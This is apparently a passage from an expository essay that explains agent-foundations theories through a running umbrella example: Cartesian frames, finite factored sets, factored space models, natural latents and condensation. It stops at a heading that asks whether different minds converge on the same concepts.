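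Adding the owner's utilities to the table shows that she can ensure a result worth at least 7 whether or not she sees the sky, but can't ensure 10 in either case. By this measure seeing the sky is worth nothing, whereas it was worth 1.8 when rain had a probability of 0.4. Ensuring considers only the worst case, as does the value an infra-Bayesian agent gives an option. Garrabrant and colleagues leave adding a probability measure over environments to future work, and they expect utility to be easier to add.

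### Free choice in a deterministic world

If the laws of physics are deterministic, whether she takes her umbrella was already settled before she thought about it, and the other rows of her table describe things that were never going to happen. Shah notes that a theory built on choice can't apply directly to deterministic physical laws.

Garrabrant had made a similar objection to other theories in *Embedded Agency* (2019), where he and Abram Demski compare Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is "playing real life". Alexei can treat the game as a function and look for the input with the best result. Emmy has no such function, because her environment contains her and her action is a fact about it, but a Cartesian frame gives her one.

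Shah answers that frames model what agency looks like "from the inside". If we already treat part of the world as able to make choices, a frame describes the situation from that part's point of view. Garrabrant likewise describes a frame as a first-person perspective added to a third-person set of worlds. He thinks functions aren't a special feature of agents. Someone looking at part of an unchanging universe can often work out one thing from another, whatever the rest of the universe is like, and the functions she finds depend on what she groups together.

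This answer is reasonable, since a person deciding about an umbrella can't treat her decision as already made. But one reader of Garrabrant's introduction raised a difficulty that the inside view doesn't remove. Microscopic physical laws don't turn two different states into the same state, so at that level each pair of options would produce its own world, and the table would only record what both sides chose.

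The four-row umbrella table differs because its eight cells hold only four worlds. If the worlds recorded which plan the owner had in mind, the eight cells would hold eight different worlds, and she would no longer observe rain. So a frame in which an agent with several options observes the weather needs worlds that leave out some detail, which the modeler chooses.

The set of worlds causes another problem when the uncertainty is mathematical. *Category-theory-first approaches*, a post on open problems for frames, points out that the theory assumes possible worlds that never come about, which fits badly with uncertainty about logical facts. Someone who doesn't know the millionth binary digit of π considers both 0 and 1, but only one of them is logically possible. Infra-Bayesian physicalism allows for this kind of uncertainty, and the post calls connecting it to frames a major open problem.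 Garrabrant turned to partitions the following year.

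## Why were frames followed by partitions, and where did the agent go?

Garrabrant came to think that two things a Cartesian frame takes for granted needed explaining. In 2021 he told Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, that the function from pairs of options to worlds was derived, though his theory treated it as basic. Pairing the options in a table also assumes that the row can change while the column stays the same, and he wanted to know what this independence consists of.

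Garrabrant worked toward an answer through Pearl's method for inferring causes. He admires the method but thinks its results depend more than people notice on the list of variables it starts from. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who misidentifies a symptom and then reasons from the wrong variables, an error the method cannot correct.

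His own theory starts from a finite set of possibilities and treats every way of dividing it as a variable. A variable is therefore just the information it carries. Suppose the umbrella owner's neighbor always correctly announces what she will do. His announcement and her choice divide the possibilities in the same way, so for Garrabrant they are a single variable, and it makes no sense to ask which of them a passer-by is responding to.

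### Factoring a set

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts that cover it, and works like a question with one answer per part. "Does it rain?" divides the four umbrella worlds into two pairs. "Does she have the umbrella?" and "Do umbrella and weather match?" pair them in two other ways. The four worlds have fifteen partitions, from the trivial partition, which has one part and so only one possible answer, to "Which world is it?", which has four parts.

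A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each picks out exactly one element. The rain and umbrella partitions form a factorization of the four worlds, because each pair of answers (rain or no rain, umbrella or no umbrella) fits exactly one world. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to the number of elements in the set. A factorization of the four worlds therefore has either one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. There is one factorization of the first kind, with the factor "Which world is it?", and there are three of the second, each using two of the three questions about rain, umbrella and match. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations and a set of twelve has 13,638,241, but a set with a prime number of elements has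 only one. Garrabrant was surprised that the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which holds over 300,000 sequences, didn't include these counts, and he added them in April 2021. Their absence suggests that the idea was new, though not that it is useful.

### What comes before what

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors whose values settle which part holds. Garrabrant uses it to define two relations:

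- Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- One partition is before another if the other's history contains its history, and strictly before it if the other's history also contains something more.

For the four umbrella worlds, the histories depend on the factorization.

| factors | history of rain | history of umbrella | history of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| which world | which world | which world | which world |
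| rain, umbrella | rain | umbrella | rain, umbrella |
| rain, match | rain | rain, match | match |
| umbrella, match | umbrella, match | umbrella | match |

The four worlds alone don't determine whether rain or umbrella comes first, because the order depends on how the worlds are factored. If the factors are rain and umbrella, neither comes before the other. If they are rain and match (whether rain and umbrella agree), rain comes strictly before umbrella. If they are umbrella and match, umbrella comes strictly before rain. With a single factor, everything happens at once.

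The model of the owner who sees the sky has a weather factor with two parts and a policy factor with four, one for each row of her table. Each of the eight pairs of weather and policy is an element, and a function assigns it one of the four worlds. The history of rain contains only the weather factor. The history of the umbrella contains both factors, because she may or may not take it under the policy "take it if it rains", and the same is true in either kind of weather. Rain therefore comes strictly before the umbrella. When she can't see the sky, her choice is a factor of its own, so rain and umbrella are orthogonal.

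Universal AI gets the same order by assuming that the agent and environment take turns. Here the order follows from the definitions, but only after a modeler has chosen the factors.

*Finite Factored Sets*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) transcript of a talk Garrabrant gave as a researcher there in 2021, has a larger example. In the Game of Life, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbors. The factors are the cells of the starting board. A cell's history is a square of nine starting cells after one step and a square of 25 after two. One cell's state comes strictly before another's if its square is smaller and lies inside the other's, and the two are orthogonal if their squares don't overlap. Garrabrant compares these histories to light cones in physics, the regions from which a signal could have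 reached a given point.

In Garrabrant's sense, "before" means something like "depends on fewer sources", so this order can differ from clock time. Suppose a newspaper reports every Friday, without error, whether it rained on Monday. The report carries the same information as Monday's weather, so its history contains only the factor for Monday's weather. If the umbrella owner's Tuesday decision depends on both Monday's and Tuesday's weather, then Friday's report comes strictly before that decision.

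The theory requires a finite set partly because otherwise there may be no smallest set of factors that settles a question. If two sets of factors each settle a question, then changing a factor that either set leaves out never changes the answer, so the factors they share are enough. That argument fails when there are infinitely many factors. Suppose each day's weather is a factor and the days never end. To know whether it rains on only finitely many days, one can ignore the first day, or the first thousand. No single day belongs to every set that settles the question, so there is no smallest one. Universal AI allows infinite interaction histories, and Garrabrant left infinite sets to future work.

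### Conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

Umbrella and rain were dependent in the story of the knee, but independent given whether the knee ached. To express this without probabilities, Garrabrant defines the history of a partition X given an event E. It is the smallest set H of factors that meets two conditions:

- Among the elements of E, the factors in H settle which part of X holds.
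- Combining the H values of one element of E with the remaining values of another always gives an element of E.

Two partitions are orthogonal given a third if, for each part of the third, their histories given that part have nothing in common.

The condition about combining values is needed because learning an event can link factors that were separate. Suppose the factors are rain and umbrella, and we learn that they match. Either factor alone is now enough to tell us whether it rains. Without the condition, {umbrella} and {rain} would therefore both qualify, and since they share no factors, there would be no smallest set. The condition rules out both sets, because combining "umbrella" from a wet day with "dry" from a dry day gives a world in which the factors don't match. The history of rain given a match therefore contains both factors, as does the history of the umbrella.

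The story of the knee needs four factors: whether the knee aches, whether it rains if the knee aches, whether she takes the umbrella if it aches, and whether she takes it if it doesn't. The histories of rain and of the umbrella both contain the factor for whether the knee aches, so the two are not orthogonal. Given that the knee aches, rain depends only on the second factor and the umbrella only on the third. Given that the knee doesn't ache, it never rains, so the history of rain is empty. Rain and umbrella are therefore orthogonal given whether the knee aches.

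The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets links this to probability. It covers every distribution in which the factors are independent, so that the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of the parts that contain it. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z exactly when, in every such distribution and for all parts x, y and z,

P(x and z) · P(y and z) = P(x and y and z) · P(z)

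This equation is conditional independence, written so that it still makes sense when z has probability 0.

One direction is easy to believe, because partitions that depend on separate independent factors must be independent. The other direction requires that whenever two partitions share a factor, some distribution makes them dependent. For example, if the factors are rain and umbrella, then rain and match share the rain factor. If she takes the umbrella with probability u, then umbrella and weather match with probability u when it rains and 1 − u when it's dry, so rain and match are dependent unless u is one half. Garrabrant's general proof writes the probability of an event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' parts, and uses the fact that a polynomial can be factored in only one way.

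### Order from two variables

The theorem lets someone draw conclusions about time from data. If two variables are independent in the data, and not because of a coincidence such as u being exactly one half, then they are orthogonal in whatever factored set produced the data.

Suppose the umbrella owner can't see the sky but obeys a light in her hall that predicts the weather. The light is wrong on 10% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, and it rains on 40% of days. This gives the following probabilities.

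| | rain | dry |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| none | 0.04 | 0.54 |

Rain and umbrella are dependent. A causal graph can explain this with an arrow from rain to umbrella, an arrow from umbrella to rain, or arrows to both from a hidden third variable. All three fit the table equally well, so Pearl's method finds no direction.

Garrabrant then asks whether rain is independent of whether umbrella and weather match. It is, because they match on 90% of wet days and 90% of dry days. The umbrella isn't, because they match on 86% of the days when she takes it and 93% of the days when she doesn't. He can now prove that rain comes before the umbrella, in any factored set that could have produced the table, including one with hidden details:

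1. Knowing about the umbrella and the match tells us whether it rains. Every factor in the history of rain is therefore in the history of the umbrella or the history of the match.
2. Rain and match are orthogonal, so no factor in the history of rain is in the history of the match. Every factor in the history of rain must then be in the history of the umbrella.
3. In the same way, rain and umbrella together tell us whether they match, so every factor in the history of the match is in the history of the umbrella.
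4. The match is uncertain, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in the history of the umbrella but not in the history of rain, so rain comes strictly before the umbrella.

We can't simply add the match to the list of variables in Pearl's method, because rain and umbrella determine it, and the method doesn't work well when some variables are functions of others.

MIRI's transcript also applies the proof to concepts. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and, independently, either blue or green. We could instead describe it with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue", which here means a green 0 or a blue 1. The proof then puts number and color strictly before grueness. Garrabrant takes this to mean that blue is a more basic concept than grue, and that we can learn this from data. He told Filan that the neurons of an artificial network might be like grue, each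 a scrambled version of something simpler.

The inference works only in the special case where rain and match are independent. They would be dependent if the light were wrong more often in dry weather than in rain. In the model of the owner who sees the sky, rain comes before the umbrella by construction, but rain and match are independent only if she is exactly as likely to adopt "always take it" as "never take it".

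Coincidences are a worse problem. If it rains on exactly half of all days and she takes the umbrella on exactly half, then rain and umbrella are each independent of whether the two match, however they are connected. The proof would put each strictly before the other, so no factored set fits these data. Reasoners who know little often assign probabilities of one half, and Garrabrant counts this as a major obstacle to using the theory for uncertainty about mathematics. Filan pointed out that the problem is wider, because the probabilities a computer can output are a vanishingly small share of all numbers. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to the theory, such as a rule that two coins are interchangeable, but he didn't know how this would affect the fundamental theorem.

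### Where the agent went

In the model of the owner who sees the sky, the weather and the policy are both factors, and nothing identifies the policy as hers. An agent can appear in a factored set only as a partition whose parts we read as its options, and we can read any partition that way. Garrabrant notes that a model with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame that doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

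He can still define much of what frames were used to define. An agent A observes an event E if A is orthogonal to whether E happens and, given that E doesn't happen, A is also orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely choose as if E were true, because its choice has no effect on E and makes no difference if E is false. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent doesn't observe what is in the boxes, because its choice affects the contents. In counterfactual mugging, the agent doesn't observe that the coin landed heads, because what it would do on heads affects what it receives on tails.

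To observe the answer to a question, such as what the weather is, an agent must consist of several parts, one for each answer, and each part must observe its own answer. The umbrella owner does this if her decision for rain and her decision for dry weather are two separate factors. If her policy is one factor with four parts, she doesn't observe the weather, because both decisions depend on that factor, and on a dry day everything she cares about depends on it too. The two models have the same four policies and four worlds, but differ in whether her two decisions can vary independently, which the modeler has to decide.

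The theory also treats some questions about what would have happened as ill-defined. In a factored set, we can change some factors of an element and keep the rest, so "if that factor had been different" has a clear meaning. When she can't see the sky, her choice is a factor, so "if she had taken the umbrella" has a clear meaning too. When she sees the sky, whether she takes the umbrella depends on both the weather and her policy, so the same phrase could mean that either one was different. A frame avoids this ambiguity by making her options the rows.

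Garrabrant's new definition of a subagent is looser than his definition for frames. A partition D screens off C from W if C and W are orthogonal given D. He takes W to be everything we care about and counts C as a subagent of D if D screens off C from W. Suppose a couple takes the umbrella only if both partners agree to. Once we know whether they took it, finding out what one partner wanted doesn't help us predict how wet they got. That partner's preference affects the world only through the couple's joint decision, so that partner is a subagent of the couple.

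But orthogonality is symmetric. If the couple's decision screens off her preference from the world, it also screens off the world from her preference, so the definition makes the world a subagent of the couple too. The definition for frames didn't have this symmetry, and Garrabrant allowed that something might have been lost. Filan asked whether restricting what counts as an agent would break the symmetry. Garrabrant saw no good reason to add a restriction, since part of his aim was to avoid deciding what counts as an agent. That makes sense for someone building general tools, but it leaves the definition unable to distinguish agents from things like the weather.

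### Loops and conflicting times

Garrabrant's interest in agents had led him to factored sets. An agent predicts the effects of its action, the prediction influences the action, and the action produces the effects. If we treat the prediction and the effects as one variable, we get a loop, which Pearl's graphs don't allow. Garrabrant, who had worked on this problem for at least three years, proposed that the prediction is a coarser version of the effects, a partition that makes fewer distinctions. In a factored set, a coarser partition never comes after a finer one, because any factors that determine the finer partition also determine the coarser one.

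Suppose the umbrella owner knows that a storm front is coming but not when it will arrive. Her decision depends on the front and her mood, while her whole afternoon depends on the front, her mood and the hour of arrival. Whether a front is coming is a coarse fact about her afternoon, so her prediction comes before her decision and her decision comes before the whole afternoon, without a loop.

Filan objected that predictions can be wrong, so a prediction isn't a function of what happens. Garrabrant agreed, but replied that a simplified model can still treat it as one. That simplification is the weak point of the proposal, because if a prediction is always a true but vague description of the future, an agent can't be mistaken.

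The theory of factored sets left Garrabrant without a definition of agency. He told Filan that he felt "a little more confused in the factored set world" about how to define agents than before. He had usually defined agency as time travel, because a future goal affects the present through the agent's planning. But he had built factored sets partly to understand time well enough that nothing would have to travel backward in it.

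Garrabrant hoped to save the idea by using the fact that factored sets allow more than one time order. X is before Y given an event E if the history of Y given E strictly contains the history of X given E. This order can conflict with the original one. For example, a person drives to the store because she wants to eat, so for her the meal in some sense comes first, while in physics the drive does. Garrabrant suggested that agents might be systems whose notions of time disagree in this way, but he called this a vague hope.

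The order can reverse, as a small example shows. Suppose the umbrella owner can't see the sky, and there are three factors: the weather, her choice, and whether her bus is late. Let "conditions" be the weather and the bus, and let "outcome" be whether her umbrella matched the weather and whether the bus was late. The history of the conditions contains two factors and the history of the outcome contains all three, so the conditions come strictly first. If we consider only days when umbrella and weather match, the outcome depends only on the bus. The history of the conditions now contains all three factors, because knowing that umbrella and weather match links the weather to her choice. The outcome therefore comes strictly before the conditions.

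Restricting attention to successful days would reverse the order even if a coin had chosen for her, so a difference between two notions of time can't be enough to make something an agent. The reversed order does look like what Garrabrant was hoping for, with success coming first and everything else arranged to suit it. But he writes that it isn't clear whether conditional time has any important philosophical meaning.

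Filan asked Garrabrant what he was content to leave as primitive, and Garrabrant named no object. He doesn't think reduction has to go down to atoms. When the pieces of a theory don't fit together, he looks one level down at what they are made of. He did this with the function and the product in a Cartesian frame, and he may not regard factors as primitive either.

### Factored space models

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) restates the theory in the usual language of probability. The set of possibilities is defined as a product with one coordinate for each factor, and random variables replace partitions. Orthogonality becomes structural independence, and time becomes structural time. A factored space model of some data consists of such a product and a function from it to the possible observations, where independent probabilities on the factors reproduce the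 probabilities of the data. Every distribution on finitely many observations has a model with a single factor, in which all uncertain variables have the same history, so the existence of a model is uninformative by itself.

A new proof of the fundamental theorem also strengthens it. If two variables are independent in all distributions close to some particular one, among those that keep the factors independent, then they are independent in every distribution that does so. For example, if two coins are fair, the first is independent of whether the two match. This independence disappears if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, so it held only because that coin was exactly fair. The two coins are independent of each other whatever their biases.

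The paper's encryption example shows a kind of independence that the theory leaves out. If we combine a message with a string of fair random bits, the encrypted text is statistically independent of the message, so someone who intercepts it learns nothing about the message. But the encrypted text's history contains the message's history, so the two are structurally dependent. Structural independence requires that two variables share no source of randomness, which is a stronger condition than carrying no information about each other.

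Garrabrant and colleagues also make the case against causal graphs more precise. Suppose we have ten thermometer readings, their average, and a report of the average that occasionally contains a typing error. If we know the average, learning the readings doesn't help us predict the report, and if we know the readings, learning the average doesn't help either. In any causal graph, these two facts would imply that the report is unrelated to both the readings and the average, which is false. No graph can therefore show exactly the independences that hold here. The same problem arises whenever a model includes both a detailed description and a summary of it, such as the motions of gas particles and the temperature of the gas.

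Conversely, one can turn any causal graph into a factored space by giving each variable one factor for each combination of values its direct causes can take. A graph with an arrow from weather to umbrella yields three factors: the weather, whether the umbrella's owner takes it if it rains, and whether she takes it if it's dry. Under these factors, she observes the weather. For the variables in the graph, structural independence then agrees with d-separation, Pearl's rule for reading independence off a graph, and one variable is structurally before another exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the first to the second.

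The paper credits part of the idea to Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens, who had already used independence among functions of variables to infer causes in 2017, though only for two yes-or-no variables.

Garrabrant and colleagues mention agents only at the end, as something the theory may help people understand. They have in mind the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that an agent is a system we describe best in terms of its goals, and the idea that an agent's actions are caused by its model of their consequences. They don't express either idea in terms of factors.

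## Where is the agent in a theory built from random variables?

Garrabrant's factored sets start from partitions and bring in probability only later. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, start from random variables, which divide up the possibilities as partitions do but come with a probability for each part. They ask when two minds that make the same predictions can be sure of sharing concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine popularized the difficulty that two models can agree on everything anyone could test and still differ completely inside. Yet people share concepts all the time. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so she must have ruled out most of its possible meanings before she heard it.

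### Two explanations of the same mornings

In the theory, Alice and Bob each have a model of two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related.

Suppose Alice and Bob watch two neighbors leave for work every morning. Both neighbors carry an umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain, which is 40% of the time, and each tosses a fair coin to choose between a red hat and a green one. Alice and Bob never hear the forecast. X₁ is the first neighbor's umbrella and hat, and X₂ is the second neighbor's. After enough mornings, Alice and Bob both know these probabilities:

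| first neighbor ↓, second neighbor → | umbrella, red | umbrella, green | none, red | none, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella, red | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| umbrella, green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| none, red | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| none, green | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two neighbors always match on umbrellas, and their hats are unrelated. Alice explains the umbrellas by a forecast that both neighbors hear. Bob might instead think that they share a barometer with four readings and take umbrellas on the lower two. Or he might suppose that there is no hidden cause and the second neighbor copies the first, in which case his latent is X₁ itself. Watching the neighbors can't show which explanation is right, because all three fit the same observations.

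Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observed variables, that they divide those variables into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, and that each has a latent that accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. They then ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that its value can be worked out from the value of his.

### Mediation and redundancy

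The answer depends on two properties a latent Λ can have.

- Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ.
- Λ is redundant over X₁ and X₂ if each of them alone determines it, which means that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A natural latent has both properties. In the example, the forecast is natural and the alternatives are not.

| latent | mediates | redundant |
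|---|---|---|
| the forecast | yes | yes |
| the barometer reading | yes | no |
| the first neighbor's umbrella and hat | yes | no |
| a constant, which explains nothing | no | yes |

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring any one region gives a good estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we learn almost nothing more about one region from the detailed state of another, unless the two are very close together.

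Their main theorem is that a latent mediating between X₁ and X₂ determines every redundant latent. Intuitively, whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent is something they have in common.

Suppose one of Bob's barometer readings were compatible with both forecasts. On days with that reading, each neighbor would carry an umbrella with some probability p between 0 and 1. Bob's latent mediates, so the neighbors would be independent on those days, and exactly one of them would carry an umbrella with probability 2p(1 − p). But the neighbors never differ, so every reading must go with a single forecast.

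The same argument works in general when the conditions hold exactly. Given any value of the mediator, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent, but they are also always equal. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither varies, so the redundant latent has only one possible value for each value of the mediator.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in the labels on their values.

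### Why nothing else comes with a guarantee

If Alice uses a natural latent, Bob's latent determines hers, because hers is redundant and his mediates by assumption. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee.

The proof relies on Bob's odd choice to suppose that the second neighbor copies the first. X₁ always mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about it. Bob can therefore use X₁ as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁. He can also use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well. Being a function of each makes her latent redundant, and since it already mediates, it is natural.

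For example, suppose Alice's latent combines the forecast with the color of the first neighbor's hat. This latent still mediates. But if Bob uses X₂ as his latent, he can't determine the hat's color from it, so he can't work out the value of Alice's latent.

This half of the result holds only if Bob may use any mediator. If Alice knew, for example, that he prefers latents with few possible values, she might be safe with some latents that aren't natural. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this when they call their conditions the most general ones "absent further constraints".

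### When the conditions hold only roughly

Exact natural latents are rare. One exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent apart from a rule of the form f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) that always holds, such as that the two umbrellas agree.

The story of the bad knee doesn't meet this condition. The knee mediates between rain and umbrella, because they are independent given whether it aches. But all four combinations of rain and umbrella occur, so a latent that each of them determined on its own would be constant and couldn't explain why they are related. There is therefore no exact natural latent, and someone who explains the figures by the knee has no guarantee that others will too. Bob could instead suppose that the umbrella owner reacts to the sky, taking her umbrella on three quarters of wet days and a third of dry ones. His latent would be the rain, and on a dry day it wouldn't determine whether her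 knee ached.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore use entropy, the average number of bits it takes to record a variable's value, to measure how far a latent falls short. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and something certain has an entropy of zero. A latent is approximately redundant if its entropy is small when we know only X₁, and also when we know only X₂.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She doesn't know the coin's bias and initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. According to the theorem, the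 bias then determines this majority side to within the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits.

A rough check gives a similar figure for the redundancy error. A batch of 1,000 flips measures the bias to within about 0.03, so Carol can be in doubt about the majority only when the bias is that close to one half. That covers 6% of the range, where the majority is close to a fair coin toss and has an entropy of about one bit. Averaged over the whole range, the entropy is about 0.06 bits.

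The example illustrates the theorem about mediators, but the majority side is not a natural latent. It doesn't mediate, because a first batch with 900 heads predicts far more heads in the second than a first batch with 550 does. The bias mediates, but a batch of flips determines it only approximately. If we round the bias coarsely, either batch usually determines the rounded value, but the batches are still related given that value. Finer rounding makes the batches nearly independent given the rounded value, but then neither batch determines it. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent over two batches of rolls, but they don't calculate the errors. They also warn that their error bound grows with the number of observed variables, so treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 is better than treating them as 1,000 separate variables.

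### The agreed split

The theory takes as given a joint distribution over what Alice and Bob observe and a way of splitting it into separate variables. They have to agree about both, but may disagree about anything else.

The natural latent depends on how the data is split into variables. Each morning in the example consists of four facts, two about umbrellas and two about hats. If Alice splits them by neighbor, the natural latent is the forecast. Suppose Bob instead groups both umbrellas into one variable and both hats into another. These variables are independent, so there is no relation to explain, and the natural latent is a constant. The forecast no longer qualifies, because nobody can work it out from the hats. Alice and Bob have seen the same mornings and assign them the same probabilities, but only Alice's split gives a reason to think of the forecast.

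Wentworth and Lorell say they usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate in space or time, which would favor Alice's split, but the mathematics doesn't require this separation. Natural latents depend on the variables one starts from, which is the same weakness Garrabrant saw in Pearl's method.

### Models without actions

Alice and Bob are the only agents in the theory, and they appear only as the owners of models. The theorems use Alice's and Bob's joint distributions, each over X₁, X₂ and its owner's latent, and would hold equally if the distributions came from two textbooks. The theory gives Alice and Bob no actions, no goals and no boundary separating them from the neighbors they watch. Wentworth and Lorell call them Bayesian agents because each has learned a model, but the theorems take the learned models as given.

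An agent can also be among the things observed, but the theory doesn't distinguish it from the rest. Suppose the umbrella owner sees the sky and takes her umbrella exactly when it rains. Let X₁ be the weather and X₂ the umbrella. The natural latent is whether it rains or, equally, whether she takes the umbrella, since the two always agree. If we swap X₁ and X₂, every statement in the theory stays true, so nothing in it records that the umbrella was her doing and the rain wasn't. A Cartesian frame records this by putting her choice in the rows and the weather in the columns, and universal AI does so by putting "umbrella" in the alphabet of actions.

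Wentworth starts with such a thin picture of a mind because of how he thinks minds develop, according to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay by a researcher who was studying his work with Lorell. The essay reports that he thinks a probabilistic model usefully describes even the bacterium *E. coli*, because its ancestors evolved under a wide range of conditions, though he doesn't believe that brains or neural networks store tables of probabilities. He expects such models to fit better the more selection a mind has been through and the more resources it has, since minds that predict and steer well need a compact model of the world.

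The essay describes being frustrated at first that Wentworth modeled people as Bayesian without arguing for it, then accepting the choice after finding no serious rival. In the comments, one reader replied that infra-Bayesianism was more convincing than most alternatives because of its guarantees when the truth is outside the set of hypotheses. Another found the reasoning behind it suspect but thought it was a good tool for computation.

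This theory connects to agents through the concepts they use. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online survey of AI safety research, lists Wentworth, Lorell and Sam Eisenstat among the people in this program and describes its plan. Researchers would work out which concepts an AI system uses, then use them to check whether the system is safe. They might also find the part of the system that works like a utility function and make the system use the user's values instead, stated in concepts the system already has. For the umbrella owner, this would mean finding whatever in her scores a soaking at 0 and a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, and replacing those scores.

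The plan assumes that the system contains a search and a target for the search, but the theory of natural latents defines neither. The theory could help someone describe what an agent wants once they have found it, but finding it takes another kind of theory, such as one for identifying agents in causal models.

### Condensation

Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also starts from random variables. He organizes information into many latents, each shared by some of the observed variables, whereas Wentworth and Lorell look for one latent shared by all of them.

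Abram Demski explains the idea in a review, *Condensation*, by imagining an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a fixed list, and the clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. For each guest, the clerk has to fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two answers overlap, the clerk should write the shared part once, in a notebook with both tags. In the probabilistic version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latents and the amount of text is entropy.

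The amount fetched is always at least the joint entropy of the answers. If the two are equal for every set of questions, Eisenstat calls the arrangement a perfect condensation. A notebook with fewer tags may rely on one with more, because the clerk always fetches the two together. Ordinary compression aims only to make the whole library short, and the result may be unreadable until someone unpacks all of it. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski says that condensation instead has local relevance, meaning that a small part of the information is enough to answer a typical question.

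*Elementary condensation*, a 2026 post by Jan Kirchner, works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is chosen from two options in that topic, such as cat or dog. The topic is one bit of information, and each word adds one more. The table compares how many bits one has to read under three ways of storing this information.

| question | bits in the answer | each word filed separately | topic filed under all three words | topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
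|---|---|---|---|---|
| one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| all three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement that files the topic under all three words is perfect. In the last column, word 1's notebook has to repeat the topic, so a reader who asks about words 1 and 2 reads it twice.

Eisenstat proved that two perfect condensations of the same variables must correspond to each other, and that the correspondence degrades gradually as they become less perfect. We can see what corresponds by adding a third neighbor to the umbrella example. The first two now live together and use one coin toss for both their hats. No latent over all three neighbors is natural, because the third shares only the forecast with the others, and the forecast doesn't explain why the housemates' hats match. Condensation assigns the forecast to all three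 neighbors, the housemates' hat color to the two of them, and the third neighbor's hat to him alone.

Bob might instead record under the housemates whether their hat is red exactly when the forecast is for rain. His notebook for the housemates then differs from Alice's, but each gives the same information when combined with the forecast. The theorem guarantees this kind of agreement, about a notebook combined with every notebook that has all of its tags plus others.

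Perfect condensation isn't always possible. Suppose it rains on exactly half of all days, and the umbrella owner takes her umbrella on exactly half of the rainy days and half of the dry ones. The questions are whether it rains, whether she has the umbrella and whether the two match. Each answer is one bit, and any two determine the third, so all three together contain two bits. But no two answers share any information that could go in a shared notebook. If each answer has its own notebook, a guest who asks all three questions has to read three bits when two would be enough. If one notebook holds everything, a guest who asks only one question has to read two bits when one would be enough. Demski notes that sometimes even an approximately perfect condensation doesn't exist.

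Another of his reservations is that the theory counts only the effort of fetching notebooks, not the effort of computing with them. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag also seems artificial to him, and hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. Like natural latents, condensation needs the two parties to start from the same list of variables. Eisenstat calls these "given" rather than observed variables, because dividing observations into variables already imposes concepts on them. The variables may themselves be concepts that someone holds.

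Eisenstat's 2026 post *Research directions in condensation* describes a condition, "almost perfect condensation", that permits small errors. If two condensations both meet it and their latents are well separated, meaning that no two of them cover nearly the same observed variables, then their latents match one to one. Without the separation, each latent in one follows from a small set of latents in the other. In his example, which he calls somewhat artificial, each observation is the sum of two rolls from a collection of dice with unknown biases. With enough observations, anyone who condenses them well will arrive at the biases.

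He also doubts that this condition will fit visual scenes, where the latent for a tree's shape covers many of the same points as the latent for one of its branches. A random walk, which goes up or down by one step at random, has a related difficulty. One person might summarize it by its position at the halfway point and then at the quarters, while another uses its positions at different times. Both summaries explain everything, but their latents don't match one to one. Eisenstat hopes for a theorem under which a few of one person's latents nearly determine each of the other's. This gap matters more than the artificial dice example because people have concepts of things like trees and branches.

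### Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

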